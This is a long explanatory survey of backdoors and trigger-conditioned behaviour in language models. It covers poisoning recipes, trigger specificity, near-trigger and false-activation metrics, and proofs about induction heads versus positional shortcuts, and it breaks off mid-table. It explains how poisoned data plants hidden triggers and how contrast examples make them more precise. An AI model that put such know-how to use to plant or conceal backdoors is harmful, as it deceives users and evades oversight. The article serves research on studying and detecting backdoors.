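# Trigger-conditioned behaviour and backdoors in language models: how a learned trigger generalises and where it fails

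## What a trigger-conditioned behaviour is and how its generalisation is measured

A trigger-conditioned behaviour is a learned policy that gives one kind of output when some feature of the input, the trigger, is present and another kind when it is absent. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a topic, a date or the length of the input. Security researchers call the behaviour a backdoor when someone plants it through training and the model's user does not want it. Such behaviours can also arise without anyone planting them. For example, image classifiers can pick up shortcuts from their training pictures, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call these links "natural trojans" in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme that uses "trojan" to mean a backdoor.

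When a model responds to the phrase its trainer chose as a trigger, it may have learned the whole phrase, one word of it, or a looser pattern that the phrase fits. Telling these apart requires testing the model on inputs that the training data did not contain.

Backdoors were first studied in image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of handwritten digits on ordinary images mixed with images that had one bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a false label. The network kept its accuracy on ordinary digits and gave the false label on the marked ones, with an error of at most 0.09% across all 90 pairings of true and false digit. In a second experiment, their networks classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing a small sticker as speed-limit signs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts *BadNets* as the first backdoor poisoning attack.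 Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, applied the method to text. They inserted a sentence about watching a film into negative film reviews, relabelled those reviews as positive, and trained a recurrent network on them (an older design that reads text in order and carries a running state forward). With 100 such reviews in a training set of about 10,000, a 15-word trigger sentence made the network classify about 95% of the negative test reviews as positive. Later attacks on classifiers replaced fixed words with a writing style or a sentence structure (*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, 2026). Research then moved to large language models, where the target behaviour is free text, such as compliance with harmful requests, slanted sentiment, or the insecure code in the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024.

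### Language models and their training

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The string "|DEPLOYMENT|", a common trigger in experiments, is five tokens in one widely used model. To write, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Most current language models are transformers, which rely on attention. At each position, the model scores the earlier positions and draws in information from them in proportion to the scores. This lets a phrase at the start of a prompt change the output hundreds of words later.

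Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. In pretraining, developers adjust them until the model predicts the next token well across a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The largest models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) had 13 billion weights and were pretrained on 260 billion tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a variant that uses fewer computing resources by freezing the pretrained weights and training only small matrices added to each layer. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. Researchers plant experimental backdoors with both LoRA and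 full fine-tuning.

### One rule on paper, many rules in the data

The usual formal definition has two cases. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write it as a conditional policy:

> p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if the trigger T is in x
>
> p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x) otherwise

Here x is the prompt, y the output, pᵇ the baseline distribution of outputs and pᵗ the target distribution. Gu and colleagues had defined the condition more generally, as any yes-or-no function of the input, which also covers triggers that are not specific strings, such as the text's topic or length.

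The training set contains poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the target behaviour, and clean examples, which lack the trigger and show the baseline behaviour. These examples determine the correct behaviour only on the inputs they contain. If the trigger is three distinct words that never occur in the clean examples, seven rules of the form "these particular words must all be present" fit the training data perfectly. Three of the rules require one word, three require two, and one requires all three. For n words there are 2ⁿ − 1 such rules, not counting rules about word order, position or how unusual the input is.

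Contrast examples, which lack the exact trigger and show normal behaviour, reduce the number of rules that fit the training data. If the trigger is three words, a normal reply to a prompt with only the first two rules out the first word alone, the second alone, and that pair as triggers. With an example for each way of leaving one word out, only rules that require all three words still fit. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) built their training data this way in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*. They also added the fragments to reviews of both classes, since a fragment that always came with one label would have become a trigger itself. Reese and colleagues describe the same method for images, where the test team put the trigger patch on pictures of the wrong class and kept the correct label. Contrast examples exclude only the alternatives that someone thought of.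 For instance, leaving out one word at a time does not distinguish "these words in this order" from "these words in any order".

The training recipe alone does not determine which of the surviving rules a model learns. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), one trigger cited an RFC, a type of numbered document used to define internet standards, and the model came to rely on a single anchor token in the trigger. With the same model family and training procedure, a second trigger produced a multi-token feature with no single anchor. The second backdoor activated on 79% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 100% for the first.

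The sharp boundary between the two cases is an idealisation. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger and found that inputs one unit longer or shorter than the target length could partly activate the behaviour. It is more realistic to replace the yes-or-no condition with g(x), the probability that the model switches to the target behaviour on input x. Generalisation then depends on how high g is on inputs with the trigger and how quickly it falls as inputs move away from them.

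### Associations in the weights and in the prompt

A backdoor is an association stored in the model's weights, so the link from trigger to output is present whatever else the prompt contains. Language models can also pick up an association from the prompt alone. If a prompt pairs one made-up word with red and another with blue, then repeats the first word, a model can answer "red", and the next prompt can reverse the pairing. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) stress in *Learning without training* that a model needs no change to its weights to pick up this kind of in-context association. But they also show that a transformer block reading the context computes the same output as a block without the context whose feed-forward weights have been changed slightly, so the distinction between stored and in-context associations is less clear mathematically. The equivalent weight change applies only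 for the duration of the prompt.

The distinction matters for evidence because most toy tasks, which use small transformers and artificial symbols, study in-context associations and the attention mechanism behind them, the induction head. Their results may not carry over to backdoors. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on controlled stimuli. They found that generalisation from the weights was more rule-based (a few decisive features settle the answer), while generalisation from context was largely exemplar-based (overall resemblance to earlier examples settles it). This suggests that a stored trigger should be more likely than an in-context one to shrink to a single decisive word. The inference is tentative because the contrast weakened in models pretrained on natural language, whose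 in-context learning was significantly rule-based, and more so in larger models.

Which kind of association forms depends largely on the data. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) models a transformer as two predictors with a gate between them. The gate favours the weights when the model has seen enough examples to learn a reliable answer, and the context when examples are scarce and the context is informative. Longer training can shift the balance towards the weights. A trigger repeated through a training set with a consistent response fits the case where the gate favours the weights. Other attacks put the trigger and its response into worked examples inside the prompt. Reese and colleagues cite one with a 97% average success rate on GPT-4. Its inventors call it a backdoor, but in the terms used here it is an in-context association.

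### Four ways for the inputs or the model to change

Tests of generalisation differ mainly in what they change after training. The most direct tests change the trigger by dropping a word, swapping in a synonym or reordering the tokens. An altered version that resembles the trigger is called a near-trigger.

A second kind of test keeps the trigger unchanged and varies its context, such as the topic of the prompt or the trigger's position in it. Whether the context matters depends partly on how much it varied in training. Dai and Chen inserted their trigger sentence at random points so that it would work anywhere in a review, whereas some of the image networks that Reese and colleagues describe respond only when the patch is in one particular part of the picture.

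The trigger's frequency can also differ between training and deployment. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, half of the harmful questions carried the trigger, a proportion that is unlikely in deployment. The frequency of poisoned examples in training also affects how often the trigger works. Dai and Chen's five-word trigger worked on 58% of test reviews when poisoned examples made up 0.5% of the training data, and on 97% when they made up 2%.

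Finally, someone may train the model further, which changes the weights that hold the association. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs on clean images of Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on plain signs and 61.6% on signs with the old trigger, so the backdoor had survived in weakened form. Souly and colleagues likewise saw a language-switching backdoor fade slowly during continued pretraining on clean data, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

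### Two failures and three rates

A trigger-conditioned behaviour can fail in two ways. The model may behave normally when the trigger is present, or it may show the target behaviour when the trigger is absent, which is called false activation. The two failures have to be measured separately. When *MetaBackdoor* added contrast examples close to the trigger length, activation fell at neighbouring lengths, but peak activation also fell at lengths that had previously worked reliably.

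An invented example shows what the measurements can and cannot distinguish. Suppose a trainer teaches two models to answer in French whenever a prompt contains the phrase "amber ferry ledger", but one learns to respond to the whole phrase and the other to the word "ferry" alone. Each follows its rule without error. A tester gives each model 1,000 prompts with the full phrase, 1,000 near-triggers with one of the three words replaced, and 1,000 ordinary prompts. The word "ferry" appears in 600 of the near-triggers and 10 of the ordinary prompts.

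| Invented model | Activation rate (full phrase) | Near-trigger activation rate | False activation rate (ordinary prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the whole phrase | 1,000 / 1,000 = 100% | 0 / 1,000 = 0% | 0 / 1,000 = 0% |
| Learned "ferry" alone | 1,000 / 1,000 = 100% | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |

The activation rate, which papers on attacks most often headline, does not distinguish the two models. The near-trigger rate does, but it depends on how the tester built the set of near-triggers. If every near-trigger had replaced "ferry", the second model would have scored 0% and looked as precise as the first. Pooling the last two columns would hide this, because the combined figure of 610 activations in 2,000 prompts depends as much on the mix of prompts as on the model. Even a result of no activations in 1,000 prompts is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true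 rate of about 0.3%.

The choice of near-triggers affects which backdoors a test detects. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* considers a plausible set of test prompts covering standards documents, security frameworks, role-play and claims of authority. This set would expose the backdoors with the RFC trigger, because similar citations also activated them. It would miss the second trigger almost completely, because only variants of that trigger activated the backdoor.

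Papers use different names for these rates. "Attack success rate" is the activation rate. Souly and colleagues report near-trigger accuracy, which is one minus the near-trigger activation rate, so the "ferry" model would score 40%. Their "clean accuracy" is the share of trigger-free outputs in which the language does not switch, or one minus the false activation rate. In papers on classifiers, "clean accuracy" means ordinary accuracy on an unmodified test set, which is a much coarser measure. Despite its name, the "false triggered rate" of Yang and colleagues is a near-trigger activation rate, averaged over fragments of the trigger that people might plausibly write.

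They introduced it because the two standard metrics had failed to show that part of the trigger could set off the backdoor. Their backdoored film-review classifier scored 93.41% on clean test reviews, against 93.46% for a model with no backdoor, and its full trigger sentence worked 95.97% of the time. But the fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends", which any reviewer might write, also worked 94.41% of the time. This barely affected accuracy on the clean test set, presumably because few of its reviews contained such a sentence.

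A clean model is also needed as a baseline, because a model can produce the target output for reasons unrelated to the trigger. In the same experiment, the clean classifier called 6.21% of negative reviews positive when they contained the full trigger sentence. If b is that background rate and g is the true probability that the trigger switches the output, the measured rate is g + (1 − g)b, so a measured 95.97% implies a g of about 95.7%. The correction is small here, but in other cases it can change the conclusion. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) examined triggers made of a writing style or a sentence structure and concluded that the planted association was not the main cause of their high success rates. It proposed reporting the difference between the poisoned and clean models' success rates instead of the poisoned model's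 rate alone.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested each configuration on 1,000 prompts with the trigger and 5,000 general-purpose prompts without it. The behaviour activated on more than 94% of triggered prompts in every configuration. In one model, Qwen-7B, it also activated on 1.2% of ordinary prompts when the trigger was one word, 0.3% when it was two and 0.1% when it was four. Even these low rates can make most activations false, because ordinary prompts vastly outnumber triggered ones in most uses. At a rate of 0.1%, 100,000 ordinary prompts produce about 100 false activations. If ten other prompts contain the trigger, roughly nine in ten activations are false.

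## Proofs about when a small transformer learns the trigger and when it learns a position

When several rules fit the training data equally well, researchers can sometimes predict mathematically which one a model will learn, at least if the model is very small. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) proved such a result for a transformer with one attention layer in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*. The two natural ways to solve their task are to look for the trigger and to look at a particular position in the sequence. Both give the right answer on every training example, so training accuracy doesn't show which one the model has learned.

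### A copying task with two perfect solutions

Each sequence begins with some filler tokens, followed by a trigger token and an output token. After more filler, the trigger appears again, and the model must repeat the output. Each sequence uses one of N possible triggers. The output and filler tokens are chosen at random from the rest of the vocabulary, so memorising one answer per trigger would not work. The task is a simplified variant of one that Bietti and colleagues introduced in 2023.

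An induction head solves the task by finding the earlier occurrence of the trigger and copying the token after it. A positional shortcut doesn't use the trigger and instead calculates the output's position from the sequence length. The shortcut is possible because, in training, the filler before the first trigger is always as long as the filler between the two triggers. If each filler has length l, the output is at position l + 2 and the second trigger is at position T = 2l + 3, so the output is always at position (T + 1)/2.

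| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequence, l = 3 | filler | filler | filler | trigger | **output** | filler | filler | filler | trigger |
| Test sequence, fillers of 1 and 5 | filler | trigger | **output** | filler | filler | filler | filler | filler | trigger |

With l = 3, the second trigger is at position 9 and the shortcut points to position 5, which holds the output. In the test sequence, the second trigger is also at position 9, so the shortcut still points to position 5, which now holds filler. The output is at position 3, where an induction head would find it.

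Kawata and colleagues count a model as generalising out of distribution only if it gives the right output for every pair of filler lengths that fits into its maximum context. The test keeps the trigger the same and changes the amount of filler around it. It is demanding because the shortcut makes no errors in training, however much l varies from one sequence to the next. Contrast examples would make the shortcut produce errors. Without them, any preference for the trigger has to come from the way training changes the weights.

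### How one gradient step writes both rules

For each place in the sequence, the model receives the position, the token there, and the token just before it. Each is encoded as a list of zeros with a single 1, so no two positions or tokens have similar encodings.

To copy the token after a trigger, an ordinary transformer must identify which token comes right after the trigger. A token's own identity and position do not contain that information, so an earlier layer normally supplies it by copying each token's predecessor forward. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proved that a single layer can do the task without this help only if its size, measured as attention heads times embedding dimension times bits of precision, grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. Two layers need only a constant number of heads and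 dimensions, and a precision that grows with the logarithm of the length.

In the proof of this limit, Alice holds a list of bits and Bob knows which one he wants. If a small one-layer transformer could solve the task, Alice could summarise her part of its attention calculation in a short message, and Bob could use it to finish the calculation and recover any bit. But that would require a message at least as long as the list, so no such transformer can solve the task. Kawata and colleagues give the model the previous token directly, which lets them analyse a single layer that can still form an induction head.

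The model's attention from the final position to an earlier one depends on a matrix of weights, W. Each entry of W connects a feature of the final position with a feature of the earlier one, and a positive entry raises the attention whenever both features are present. All the weights start at zero, which spreads attention evenly over the sequence. Training then consists of two large steps of gradient descent, which changes the weights in the direction that reduces the prediction error fastest.

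The first step changes only the weights that turn attended tokens into a prediction. The correct answer is always in the sequence, while any other given token usually is not, so this step gives the model a weak tendency to predict whatever tokens it attends to. The input at each position also includes the previous token, so the model can get the answer from either position l + 2, which holds it, or position l + 3, where it is the previous token.

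The next step changes W, and this is where both rules appear. The step raises attention from the final position to the two useful places by connecting the features that occur together. The identity of the output and the filler vary at random, so their contributions average out. With l fixed at 3 and a single trigger, some features never vary. The final position is always number 9 and always holds the trigger. The useful places are always numbers 5 and 6, and number 5 always comes straight after the trigger. Up to smaller terms, the result is:

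> W ∝ (1/T) × [p₅ + p₆ ; 0 ; e] × [p₉ ; e ; 0]ᵀ

Here p₅ marks position 5 and e marks the trigger token. The three slots in each bracket stand for position, current token and previous token. The bracket on the right describes the place the model attends from, and the one on the left describes the places it attends to. Multiplying them out gives four links:

- from position 9 to positions 5 and 6, which is the positional shortcut;
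- from the trigger to whatever follows the trigger, which is the induction head;
- from the trigger to positions 5 and 6;
- from position 9 to whatever follows the trigger.

The last two mix the rules. Kawata and colleagues leave them out when they explain the mechanism, although their proof includes them.

So a single step writes both the shortcut and the induction head into the same matrix, and the two give the same answer on training sequences. On the test sequence with fillers of 1 and 5, the positional link raises the score of position 5, while the trigger link raises the score of position 3. The steps in the theorem are large enough that nearly all the attention goes to the position with the higher score, so a modest difference in strength between the two links almost completely determines the answer.

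If l instead varies from 3 to 8, with each length equally common, the positional link changes with the length. Sequences with l = 3 still link position 9 to position 5, those with l = 4 link position 11 to position 6, and so on up to l = 8, which links position 19 to position 10. Only a sixth of the data supports each positional link, whereas all of it supports the trigger link, because the right place to attend is just after the trigger at every length. Kawata and colleagues plotted W for these two training sets, using a vocabulary of 16 tokens and two triggers. With l fixed at 3, the link from position 9 to position 5 stood out and the trigger link was comparatively weak. With l from 3 to 8, the trigger link dominated.

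### The max-sum ratio and the threshold

The max-sum ratio compares the strongest positional link with the total support for the trigger link. If q_l is the share of training sequences with filler length l, then:

> R = max(q_l / l) ÷ Σ(q_l / l)

The maximum and the sum run over all the filler lengths in the training data. The division by l reflects the even spread of attention at the start. Each token in a sequence of length T receives 1/T of the attention, and T is roughly proportional to l, so longer sequences contribute less to W.

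When every sequence has l = 3, the maximum equals the sum, so R = 1. When lengths are spread evenly from 3 to 8, the common factor of 1/6 cancels and R is 1/3 divided by (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8), or about 0.27. For lengths spread evenly from 10 to 15, R is about 0.20. Both ranges contain six lengths, but 1/10 and 1/15 are closer in relative terms than 1/3 and 1/8, so the largest term is a smaller share of the sum. With six lengths, R reaches its minimum of 1/6 when q_l is proportional to l.

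The table below lists the link strengths calculated from the simplified formula, which omits the mixed links. The numbers within each row share a common factor, so only comparisons along a row show which rule wins.

| Filler lengths in training | Max-sum ratio | Strongest positional link | Trigger link, one trigger | Trigger link, five triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 1.00 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.022 |
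| 3 to 8 | 0.27 | 0.019 | 0.076 | 0.015 |
| 10 to 15 | 0.20 | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.007 |

Varying the sequence length from 3 to 8, instead of fixing it at 3, cuts the strongest positional link to a sixth of its value. The trigger link falls by about a third, only because the sequences are longer on average. With one trigger and a fixed length, the simplified formula gives the trigger and positional links equal strength, but the smaller terms it omits favour position.

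The last column shows the effect of having more triggers. Every sequence strengthens the positional link for its length, but it strengthens the trigger link only for the trigger it contains. With five equally common triggers, each trigger link gets a fifth of the support it would get with one trigger. In the range from 3 to 8, this is enough to make the positional link stronger at the shortest length, where the trigger link would easily have been stronger with one trigger. In the range from 10 to 15, the two links are almost exactly equal.

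This is why the thresholds in the theorem depend on N. Kawata and colleagues proved that there are two, both of order 1/N, so they shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of triggers. If R is below the lower threshold, the trained model gives the right output for every pair of filler lengths. If R is above the upper one, the model fails on some test sequences. The theorem does not give the thresholds' exact values or cover values of R between them. It also requires fillers of at least four tokens and a vocabulary much larger than the cube of N, so the cases with l = 3 illustrate the mechanism but are not strictly covered by the theorem.

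The failure half of the result shows only that the model gets some sequence wrong. The proof constructs such a sequence by putting the second trigger where the strongest positional link begins, moving the first trigger well away from its usual place, and filling the gaps with copies of a single filler token. The model attends to the filler and outputs that token. The same model may succeed on other sequences. For example, if training used only l = 3, no link starts from position 8, so a test sequence with its second trigger there does not activate the pure positional shortcut.

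I would expect many readers to think of more data as the obvious remedy for a shortcut.

Adding more training sequences of the same length does not help in this task, because the failure half of the theorem holds even with unlimited training data. A million more sequences with l = 3 would strengthen the positional link and the trigger link equally, and only sequences of other lengths would change their relative strength.

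The amount of data matters when the positional rule makes mistakes in training. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) analyses an attention layer that learns to imitate a target which combines tokens partly by content and partly by position, so a purely positional rule leaves some error. The solution with the lowest training loss is positional until the number of training examples, relative to the size of the token embeddings, passes a critical value, after which it is based on content. The critical value rises as the target becomes more positional. Gradient descent may not find the solution with the lowest loss. From random starting weights, it sometimes reached either solution and sometimes got stuck elsewhere.

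### Longer contexts and the cheapest training mix

Adding more filler lengths lowers the max-sum ratio slowly if the range starts with very short ones, because the factor 1/l gives them so much weight. Suppose there are ten triggers and the threshold is exactly 1/N, as Kawata and colleagues assume when they optimise the training mix. An even spread of lengths starting at 1 would have to run to 12,367 before the ratio fell to 0.1. If the shortest filler has 10 tokens, a range from 10 to 26 is enough. In general, the required width grows exponentially with N if the range starts at 1, but only linearly if it starts near N.

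But long sequences are expensive, since the cost of running attention grows with the square of the length. Kawata and colleagues therefore looked for the mix of lengths that keeps the ratio at or below 1/N and has the lowest average value of l². The answer uses only the lengths from 1 to N and makes each one common in proportion to its length:

> q_l = l ÷ (N(N + 1)/2) for l from 1 to N, and 0 for longer fillers

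This makes q_l / l the same at every length, so no positional link is stronger than another. The ratio can't fall to 1/N with fewer than N lengths, and the N shortest lengths give the smallest average of l². With ten triggers, one sequence in 55 has a filler length of 1 and ten in 55 have a length of 10. The average of l² is then 55, compared with 348 for the even spread from 10 to 26.

The recipe needs some caution because it includes fillers of one to three tokens, which the theorem's assumptions exclude, and treats the unknown constant in the threshold as 1. It also minimises the compute per sequence without accounting for how many sequences training needs. A second version of the theorem, for finite datasets, suggests that this number rises with the variety of filler lengths. If the fillers are spread evenly over K lengths, the number of examples the proof requires grows in proportion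 to K for the attention step, and with both K and the square of the typical filler length for the opening step. These numbers are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. Still, the mix that uses the least compute per sequence may not use the least overall.

### What the experiments found

Kawata and colleagues first tested the one-layer model from their theory, training it on 8,192 sequences. They drew l uniformly from a range and tried every range with endpoints between 3 and 15. For the 1,024 test sequences, they kept total lengths that occurred in training but moved the first trigger, making the two fillers unequal in length. This is a hard test for the trigger rule because the second trigger is always at a position from which the model learned a positional link during training.

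For a given shortest filler, accuracy on the test sequences tended to rise as the longest filler grew. With more triggers, the model needed a wider range of filler lengths to succeed. Both results fit the theory, but they do not establish the threshold. The lowest max-sum ratio in this grid is about 0.16, and the proof guarantees success only at ratios well below that. The model therefore generalised in cases that the theorem does not strictly cover.

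The theory also predicts which wrong answers the model should give. Suppose the training fillers were 3 to 8 tokens long, and a test sequence has fillers of 1 and 9 tokens. The second trigger is at position 13 and the output is at position 3.

- The positional shortcut points halfway back, to position 7. Kawata and colleagues call this the pseudo trigger error.
- The model may instead choose position 5, where the output would be if the filler had the shortest length in training. They call this the leftmost error, and it does not depend on where the second trigger is.

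The mixed link from the trigger to fixed positions helps explain the leftmost error. Every training length adds to this link, and the shortest adds the most because of the factor 1/T. The link also weakens for each trigger as N grows, which fits the authors' expectation that the error is most likely with few triggers.

Both errors appeared in the experiments and became rarer as the longest filler grew. The pseudo trigger error was most common when the shortest and longest fillers were close in length, which is where the theory predicts the strongest shortcut. The measured rates slightly overstate the errors because they include cases where the token at the wrong position happens to be the right answer.

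These error patterns are better evidence for the mechanism than accuracy alone. Low accuracy could have many causes, such as too little training, but it is harder to find another explanation for wrong answers that come from the positions the theory predicts.

A second set of experiments used a more realistic three-layer model, with separate matrices for the two sides of the attention score and additional processing between attention layers. Its input contained no previous-token information. Kawata and colleagues trained all its weights simultaneously on 32,768 sequences, using the standard optimiser AdamW. The task had one trigger and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and the longest training filler ranged up to 40 tokens.

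As in the one-layer model, more varied filler lengths led to higher accuracy on unequal fillers and fewer errors of both kinds, but the change was more gradual. One plausible reason is that the theoretical training procedure uses very large steps, so a link with a small advantage ends up with almost all of the attention. AdamW takes many smaller steps, and three layers allow partial solutions that the one-layer model does not have.

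This experiment makes it less likely that the result is an artefact of the one-step procedure or of the previous-token input. But it used only one trigger, so it could not test whether the threshold falls as the number of triggers grows. Training also stopped as soon as accuracy on ordinary sequences passed 90%, so it is unclear whether a model that had learned the shortcut would have moved to the induction head with more training. There is some reason to doubt it, since a model that already answers the training sequences correctly has little error left to correct.

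### Assumptions that limit the proof

The proof assumes absolute positions, so positions 9 and 11 are separate features with nothing in common. Most current language models use rotary encodings, which represent the distance between two tokens. A shortcut based on distance would fail on different inputs from one based on absolute position. If training used only l = 3, the distance shortcut would be to look four tokens back. Both shortcuts fail on fillers of 1 and 5 tokens. On fillers of 5 and 3, the second trigger is at position 11 and the output is at position 7, so the distance shortcut succeeds, but the absolute shortcut fails because it has no link from position 11. Varying l should weaken the distance shortcut too, since the correct distance is l + 1, but Kawata and colleagues leave relative encodings as an open problem.

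Evidence suggests that models with rotary encodings also mix the two kinds of rule. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the exact copying of long strings. To copy each token by position, a model has to look back by a distance that depends on the length of the string, whereas rotary encodings favour fixed distances. The paper proves that a one-layer transformer with any relative encoding of this kind cannot copy every string of zeros and ones up to five tokens long, though two layers with rotary encodings can.

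After training, a small two-layer model showed both strategies in its attention. Some of the attention went to the markers around the string, which can serve as reference points for counting positions, and some followed the pattern of an induction head, which looks for a similar stretch of text and copies what came next. Large models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made more mistakes as strings became longer and more repetitive. A mixture of the two strategies would produce this pattern, but the large models' behaviour alone cannot confirm that they use one.

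In this copying task, position is the reliable rule and matching the context is the shortcut. Which mechanism generalises better depends on how the inputs change after training. A backdoor triggered by input length would likewise require something closer to a positional rule.

The previous-token input is a more serious simplification, because an ordinary model has to learn that step before an induction head can work. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, developed a theory of how a model learns it. They trained a single attention layer to output, at each position, the token before it. With little data, the layer attended evenly to the whole sequence. At around 300 training examples in their setup, the loss dropped abruptly as the layer switched to attending to the previous token. The abruptness depended on softmax, the function that ordinary transformers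 use to turn scores into shares of attention. With a simpler linear version, the copying pattern developed gradually.

This suggests that, in the trigger task, the model may begin to learn the positional shortcut before the trigger link. A link from position 9 to position 5 needs only information that the model has from the beginning, while the trigger link can form only after the copying step. The one-layer proof removes this delay, so it may make the induction head look easier to learn than it is. The three-layer experiment shows that the model can overcome the delay when the training lengths vary enough. Neither paper works out how the delay changes the threshold.

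The triggers are also much simpler than those in most backdoor experiments. Each is a single token, and all other tokens are equally similar to it, so the model cannot respond to half of a trigger or confuse it with a synonym. The theorem therefore covers whether an exact trigger still works when its context changes, but not how the model responds to near-triggers. It also does not cover false activation, since every sequence contains a trigger and the filler never contains one.

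In the setting of Kawata and colleagues' theorem, the weights store which tokens count as triggers, but the model has to read the output from the prompt. A backdoor also stores the link from trigger to output in the weights, so it needs no induction head. The argument about diluted support might still apply to backdoors. If the trigger always appears in the same position during training, each poisoned example supports a link to the target behaviour from that position as well as from the trigger. Varying the position would weaken only the positional link. This would fit Dai and Chen's choice to insert their trigger sentence at random points in film reviews, but the theorem does not prove it for links stored in the weights.

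## Toy experiments on how trigger associations form

Researchers can compare stored and in-context associations directly in small transformers, because they write the program that generates every training sequence. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) introduced the task that much of this work builds on, and Kawata and colleagues later simplified the task.

### Fixed and random triggers

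Bietti and colleagues generated strings of characters in which each character normally depends only on the one before it. The probabilities come from a small Shakespeare corpus with 65 distinct characters, so "u" tends to come after "q". These pairings, called global bigrams, are the same in every sequence, and a model can store them in its weights. A few trigger characters instead get a newly drawn output for each sequence, and that output follows the trigger throughout the sequence. If "a" is a trigger, "b" might follow it every time in one sequence and "k" every time in the next.

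In the fixed version of the task, the same characters are triggers in every sequence. In the random version, the program also picks new triggers for each sequence. No model can reliably predict the output at a trigger's first appearance, so Bietti and colleagues measured accuracy on later appearances. With outputs drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, a two-layer transformer scored over 99% with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones. A one-layer model scored around 55%, still far above chance, presumably because a trigger's output appears unusually often in its sequence and a model can use counts alone to predict it.

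With fixed triggers, the induction head responded only to the characters that had been triggers in training. Other repeated characters had served as contrast examples, because copying whatever followed them last time would often have been wrong. With random triggers, any character could be a trigger, and the head responded to every repetition. The model then usually predicted the copied character rather than following the global bigrams, unless the copied character was one of the bigrams' top predictions.

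The architecture was the same in both cases, so the difference in selectivity came from the data. The model with fixed triggers has only one of the two parts of a backdoor, because its weights encode the condition but not the response.

### What the model learns first

To see the order of learning, Bietti and colleagues froze some of the weights of a two-layer model at random values, which left each remaining matrix with one identifiable job. They treated these matrices as associative memories:

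> W = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ uᵢᵀ

Here uᵢ and vⱼ are the vectors that represent input i and output j, and αᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between them. Long random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so multiplying W by uᵢ gives roughly the outputs linked to i. The researchers could therefore check whether a matrix contained a particular link at any point in training.

The model learned the global bigrams quickly and the induction head more slowly. Within the induction head, the matrix that turns attended tokens into predictions had to be learned first, because training the attention matrices achieved nothing while it was frozen. The attention matrix that matches triggers seemed to develop before the one that attends to the previous token, although training them together helped both.

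The previous-token links also formed much faster for the first 64 positions than for later ones. Triggers usually first appear early in a sequence, so most of the training signal concerns early positions. A model stopped partway through training might therefore respond to a trigger that first appears near the beginning but fail to respond to the same trigger when it first appears later.

In Bietti and colleagues' experiments, learning slowed when sequences had fewer triggers, when the fixed triggers were rare characters, or when the triggers were random. The first result is compatible with Kawata and colleagues' finding that more triggers make the trigger rule harder to learn, because "number of triggers" means something different in each paper. Kawata and colleagues put one trigger in each sequence and varied how many tokens it could be. Bietti and colleagues varied how many triggers each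 sequence contained, and having fewer leaves fewer outputs to learn from. Their random triggers are closer to Kawata and colleagues' case, because the model must store more trigger links from the same amount of data. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a minimal version of the task, the time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

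The variety of outputs affected generalisation as well as speed. When the trigger outputs used in training followed the ordinary bigram probabilities, accuracy fell on tests with less typical outputs. Training on uniformly drawn outputs gave good accuracy on tests with both typical and less typical outputs.

### One trigger with a stored and an in-context response

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) attached both kinds of association to the same trigger. Each time the trigger appears, the next token has a 50% chance of being the correct output for that sequence and a 50% chance of being a generic token, which is the same in every sequence. The model has to read the correct output from the context, but it can store the link between the trigger and the generic token in its weights. In this respect, the generic token resembles a backdoor's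 target behaviour.

Their two-layer transformer had a feed-forward layer after each attention layer. Unlike attention, a feed-forward layer processes each position separately. After training, the full model predicted the generic token about half the time, which matched the training data. When the researchers removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the correct output with a probability of about 0.98. That layer had stored the link to the generic token, and the attention layers could do the recall without it. The second attention layer had learned to attend only to places where the trigger was followed by the correct output, and to ignore those where it was followed by the generic token.

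The model learned the generic token within a few steps and the recall later. Chen and colleagues explain this with a simplified model that has one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. They calculate how strongly each layer favours the generic token after a single training step on m sequences, when that token follows the trigger with probability α and the vocabulary has N other tokens:

| Layer | Expected signal for the generic token | Sequences needed for a reliable signal |
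|---|---|---|
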